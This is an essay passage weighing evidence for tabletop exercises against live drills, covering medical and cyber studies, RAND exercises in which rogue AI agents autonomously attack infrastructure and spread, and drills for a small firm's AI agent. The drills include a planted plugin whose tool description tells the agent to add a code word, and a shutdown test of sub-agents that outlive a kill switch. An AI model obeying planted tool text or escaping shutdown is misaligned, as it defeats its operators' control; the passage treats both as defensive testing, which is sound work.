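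## What do tabletop exercises show, and what do they miss?

Tarnfield's exercise would give the company a list of repairs and a record of how long each decision took. It's harder to say whether the company would handle a real attack better afterward. Researchers have collected participants' opinions, examples of gaps that exercises exposed and someone later fixed, and measurements of how people perform in simulated or real incidents. Opinions are easy to collect, but there are hardly any measurements from real incidents.

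### Opinions, repairs and performance

The most relevant review, *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024), examined 140 papers published up to mid-2023 and found 14 on IT or cybersecurity exercises that met its criteria. Only three of the 14 assessed participants, and only one of those used anything more structured than general observation. None of the three followed participants into a real incident. *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, a thesis on more technical exercises in which one team attacks and another defends, also describes the evidence of learning as often anecdotal.

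Emergency medicine has somewhat better evidence. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies, many of which measured more than one thing. Ten recorded participants' reactions, ten tested what they had learned, and eight scored their performance during the exercise. Only two looked at what people did afterwards, and three looked at results for their organisations. The only randomised trial involved 83 paramedic students and ended with a test one week later.

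One of those studies did involve a real emergency. In March 2017, health workers in Manchester took part in a tabletop exercise and a live exercise about a mass-casualty attack. The live exercise tracked simulated patients in real time. Two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing.

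Of the 20 respondents who had attended only the live exercise, 19 said it had helped them respond, compared with two of the five who had attended only the tabletop exercise. Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the tabletop exercise was mainly for commanders, whose jobs on the night were different. Staff who had attended any exercise felt better prepared than those who hadn't, but the two groups rated their own performance almost equally (4.06 and 3.94 on average). All the evidence is self-reported by people who chose to respond, although the paper calls it strong and objective.

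The interviews contain better evidence that exercises lead to repairs. One person involved in supplying blood said staff had fixed a few basic problems after the exercise, so they could concentrate on getting blood to patients that night. Another said the live exercise had given managers enough confidence in a draft plan for distributing casualties to use it. Such repairs don't always follow, and Skryabina and colleagues note that the same problems often recur in exercises and real emergencies.

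In cybersecurity, the figure that comes closest to measuring the effect of exercises on real incidents is from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Its *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly run tabletop exercises and breach drills are 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. If 10 in 100 organisations without regular exercises had such an event, about 9 in 100 with them would. According to Computer Weekly, the analysis compared thousands of organisations' security self-assessments with their insurance claims.

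This correlation is strange, because practising the response to a breach doesn't obviously prevent one. The likely explanation is that companies that run exercises also do other things well, and Marsh McLennan links planning with good security habits. Marsh McLennan also has a commercial interest in the subject. Tarnfield would want to know whether companies that had practised recovered faster or lost less once an attack began, and the figure doesn't measure that.

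Performance inside an exercise is easier to measure. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 teams with 76 learners in five sessions, using software that recorded every action and email. A statistical model based on these records predicted which tasks a team would complete, with an AUC of about 0.80 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Teams did worse when their emails reflected a different level of thinking from the one the task required, such as passing on a fact when they needed to make a judgement, but this mismatch explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The study had no untrained comparison group, so it can't establish that the exercises made anyone better at responding.

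### RAND's exercises with officials and analysts

RAND, a US research institute, has published findings from two sets of AI exercises. In both, players took government roles and faced a crisis in two stages.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second stage, another company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

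The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because no one had agreed in advance what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Acting against the developer was awkward because the government would have had to admit it had backed the wrong project.

The second set is about AI agents that nobody controls. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one scenario four times, with 50 players in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each two-hour session began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own and were spreading worldwide.

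Players favoured preparing for a military confrontation if they blamed China, but wanted China's help with containment if they blamed a rogue AI agent. They doubted that the government could shut down only the dangerous machines, and said it had no detailed plan for finding and stopping them. They identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

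That last finding also applies to a company with a hostile plugin, since Tarnfield can pause its agent before it knows the cause. Just as the European officials debated what counts as a crisis, a small company's bookkeeper needs to know whether one wrong account number is enough reason to stop the agent. Like the officials, Tarnfield would depend on a supplier's account of its own failure.

Other findings don't transfer to Tarnfield, which has no diplomatic choices to make and can't create a new agency to investigate its provider. The pace also differs. A week passes between the two stages of the rogue-agent scenario, and Tarnfield's agent would make about 121,000 tool calls in that time. Ministers can leave the technical work to others, but at Tarnfield somebody in the room has to know which screen to use to cancel the mail plugin's access.

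RAND's findings come from what players said. They are a useful list of gaps, but they don't show that any government has since closed one, or that the players would do better in a real crisis.

### What software and AI add

Exercises run on software can get closer to real work. In *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026), Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues draw 24 lessons from 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates. Their platform can release an inject when a team completes a task instead of at a fixed time, and it offers simplified versions of real tools. To block an attacker, for instance, a player has to enter the right address into a simulated firewall.

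Generative AI helped with small, well-defined parts of the preparation. It rewrote emails so that each invented character kept a consistent voice, produced variations on injects and found places where the scenario didn't allow for something a team might do. At Tarnfield, it might flag that the planner hadn't decided what happens if players disconnect the server before inject 6. People still had to judge what the exercise should achieve, whether its logic worked and how hard it should be. The team is also trying out AI that suggests scores for players' answers, which an instructor then confirms or changes. In early use, this seems to save a lot of time.

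The software also caused exercises to stall when players skipped an action that the designer thought was obvious, because the next inject never arrived. Fully automated exercises can reach hundreds of people, but they lose the discussion with a facilitator afterwards, where Vykopal and colleagues believe most of the learning happens. Trainees consistently wanted more time for this discussion. These lessons are informed opinions about teaching, drawn from questionnaires and from discussions among eight instructors. The researchers did not test whether the trainees later handled incidents better.

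AI can also replace the other players. In *AgentBnB*, Anwar and Liu (2025) turned Backdoors & Breaches, a card game about uncovering the hidden stages of an attack, into a browser game with AI teammates and an AI tutor. Four graduate students each played it alone for about an hour. Asked how likely they were to use each version, they gave the AI version an average of 4.25 and the cards 2.25 on a five-point scale.

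The comparison was unfair. The students had no access to the cards during the study, and the survey told them that the card game was for groups and needed a facilitator, then asked which version they would use to prepare for a job interview. All four got full marks on a three-question quiz after playing, but they hadn't taken it beforehand, so the scores don't show whether they learned anything from the game. One also failed an attention check. The trial showed that the game is playable and that this kind of practice needs little organising.

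### Talking about revocation does not show that it works

In a tabletop exercise, a player says "I revoke the token" and the facilitator moves on. In a real incident, the player might choose the wrong token or lack permission to revoke it, or the storage service might keep accepting it after it was revoked. Trivy's developers believed they had rotated their credentials and would probably have said so in an exercise. Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier research in which practice under realistic pressure exposed many errors that discussion had missed.

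A tabletop exercise can make matters worse if participants leave more confident in a control that doesn't work. Tarnfield can use three inexpensive drills to check whether its controls work.

In a timed rotation drill, the administrator issues a spare cloud token with the same settings as the agent's, but with access to only one dummy invoice. A colleague uses it to download the invoice once a minute. At 10:00 the finance manager announces that someone has stolen the token. Suppose the administrator revokes it at 10:07, and the last successful download is at 10:31. Practice could shorten the seven minutes before revocation, but not the 24 minutes that the token kept working afterwards, which depend on the token and the service. Tarnfield should repeat the drill for each type of credential, and finish by checking that a test agent works with the replacements.

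A **live shutdown drill** uses a test agent running on a separate copy of the platform with invented invoices. Before the drill, the developer gives the agent a queued email, a scheduled job and a sub-agent, because a kill switch is likely to miss these. Someone who doesn't normally operate the platform then has to stop everything using only the written instructions. Afterwards, the developer checks whether the email went out, the job ran or the sub-agent made another call.

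One successful shutdown is weak evidence that the next one will work. If each attempt had a 45% chance of failing, five successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. A failure is much more informative because it reveals something to fix that day.

**A planted harmless plugin.** The developer writes a plugin that returns today's date, and Tarnfield approves it on the test platform. Some days later, the developer adds a sentence to its tool description asking the agent to include a code word in its replies. The plugin also starts contacting a server that Tarnfield owns, without sending data. The hash check should detect the new description, and the firewall should detect the connection. If the code word appears in a reply, the model followed the planted instruction.

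The drill also tests how quickly people respond. If the firewall raises an alert on Monday and nobody opens it until Thursday, Tarnfield loses three days even though the detector worked. A manager outside the response should know about the drill, so that nobody calls the bank or the police over a fake attack. Catching this plugin wouldn't mean that Tarnfield could catch every other one; postmark-mcp, for example, would have got past both checks.

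### What the drills leave out

Supporters of tabletop exercises can reply that many responses fail for reasons that no technical drill would reveal. The administrator in the rotation drill already knows that they may revoke the token, because the drill requires it. In a real incident, they might wait an hour for a director's permission. RAND's players found that plans, thresholds and channels for information were missing by trying to make decisions together. In research that Skryabina and colleagues summarise, participants in tabletop exercises most valued the discussion and the contacts they made.

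Tabletop exercises can also cover events that are impractical to stage. Tarnfield can't arrange a real intrusion at its model provider and shouldn't send customers a false warning to see how they react, but it can talk through both scenarios.

| What Tarnfield needs to know | Tabletop exercise | Live drill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a shutdown? | Yes, if players must name the person | Only if the drill requires a real order |
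| Whom will the bank accept as a deputy? | Reveals that nobody knows | No |
| When does a revoked token stop working? | No | Yes, the rotation drill |
| What keeps running after a shutdown? | Guesses only | Yes, the shutdown drill |
| Would anyone notice a changed plugin? | No | For the planted change only |
| What can it tell customers while facts are missing? | Yes | No |

Tarnfield's tabletop exercise takes ten people three hours, or 30 hours of work plus planning, while two people could do a rotation drill in an hour. Tarnfield could therefore hold the full exercise once a year and a drill every month. A year may be a long gap, though. People who responded to the Manchester bombing stressed that an exercise from two months earlier was still fresh in their minds, and one doubted it would have helped as much after six months.

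The 2024 review by Vykopal and colleagues suggests a way to combine the two, by having players carry out simulated actions instead of only describing them. Tarnfield could also use its drill results in the next tabletop exercise. When a player says they would revoke the cloud token, the facilitator can ask them to find the right screen, then announce that the thief kept downloading invoices for another 24 minutes.
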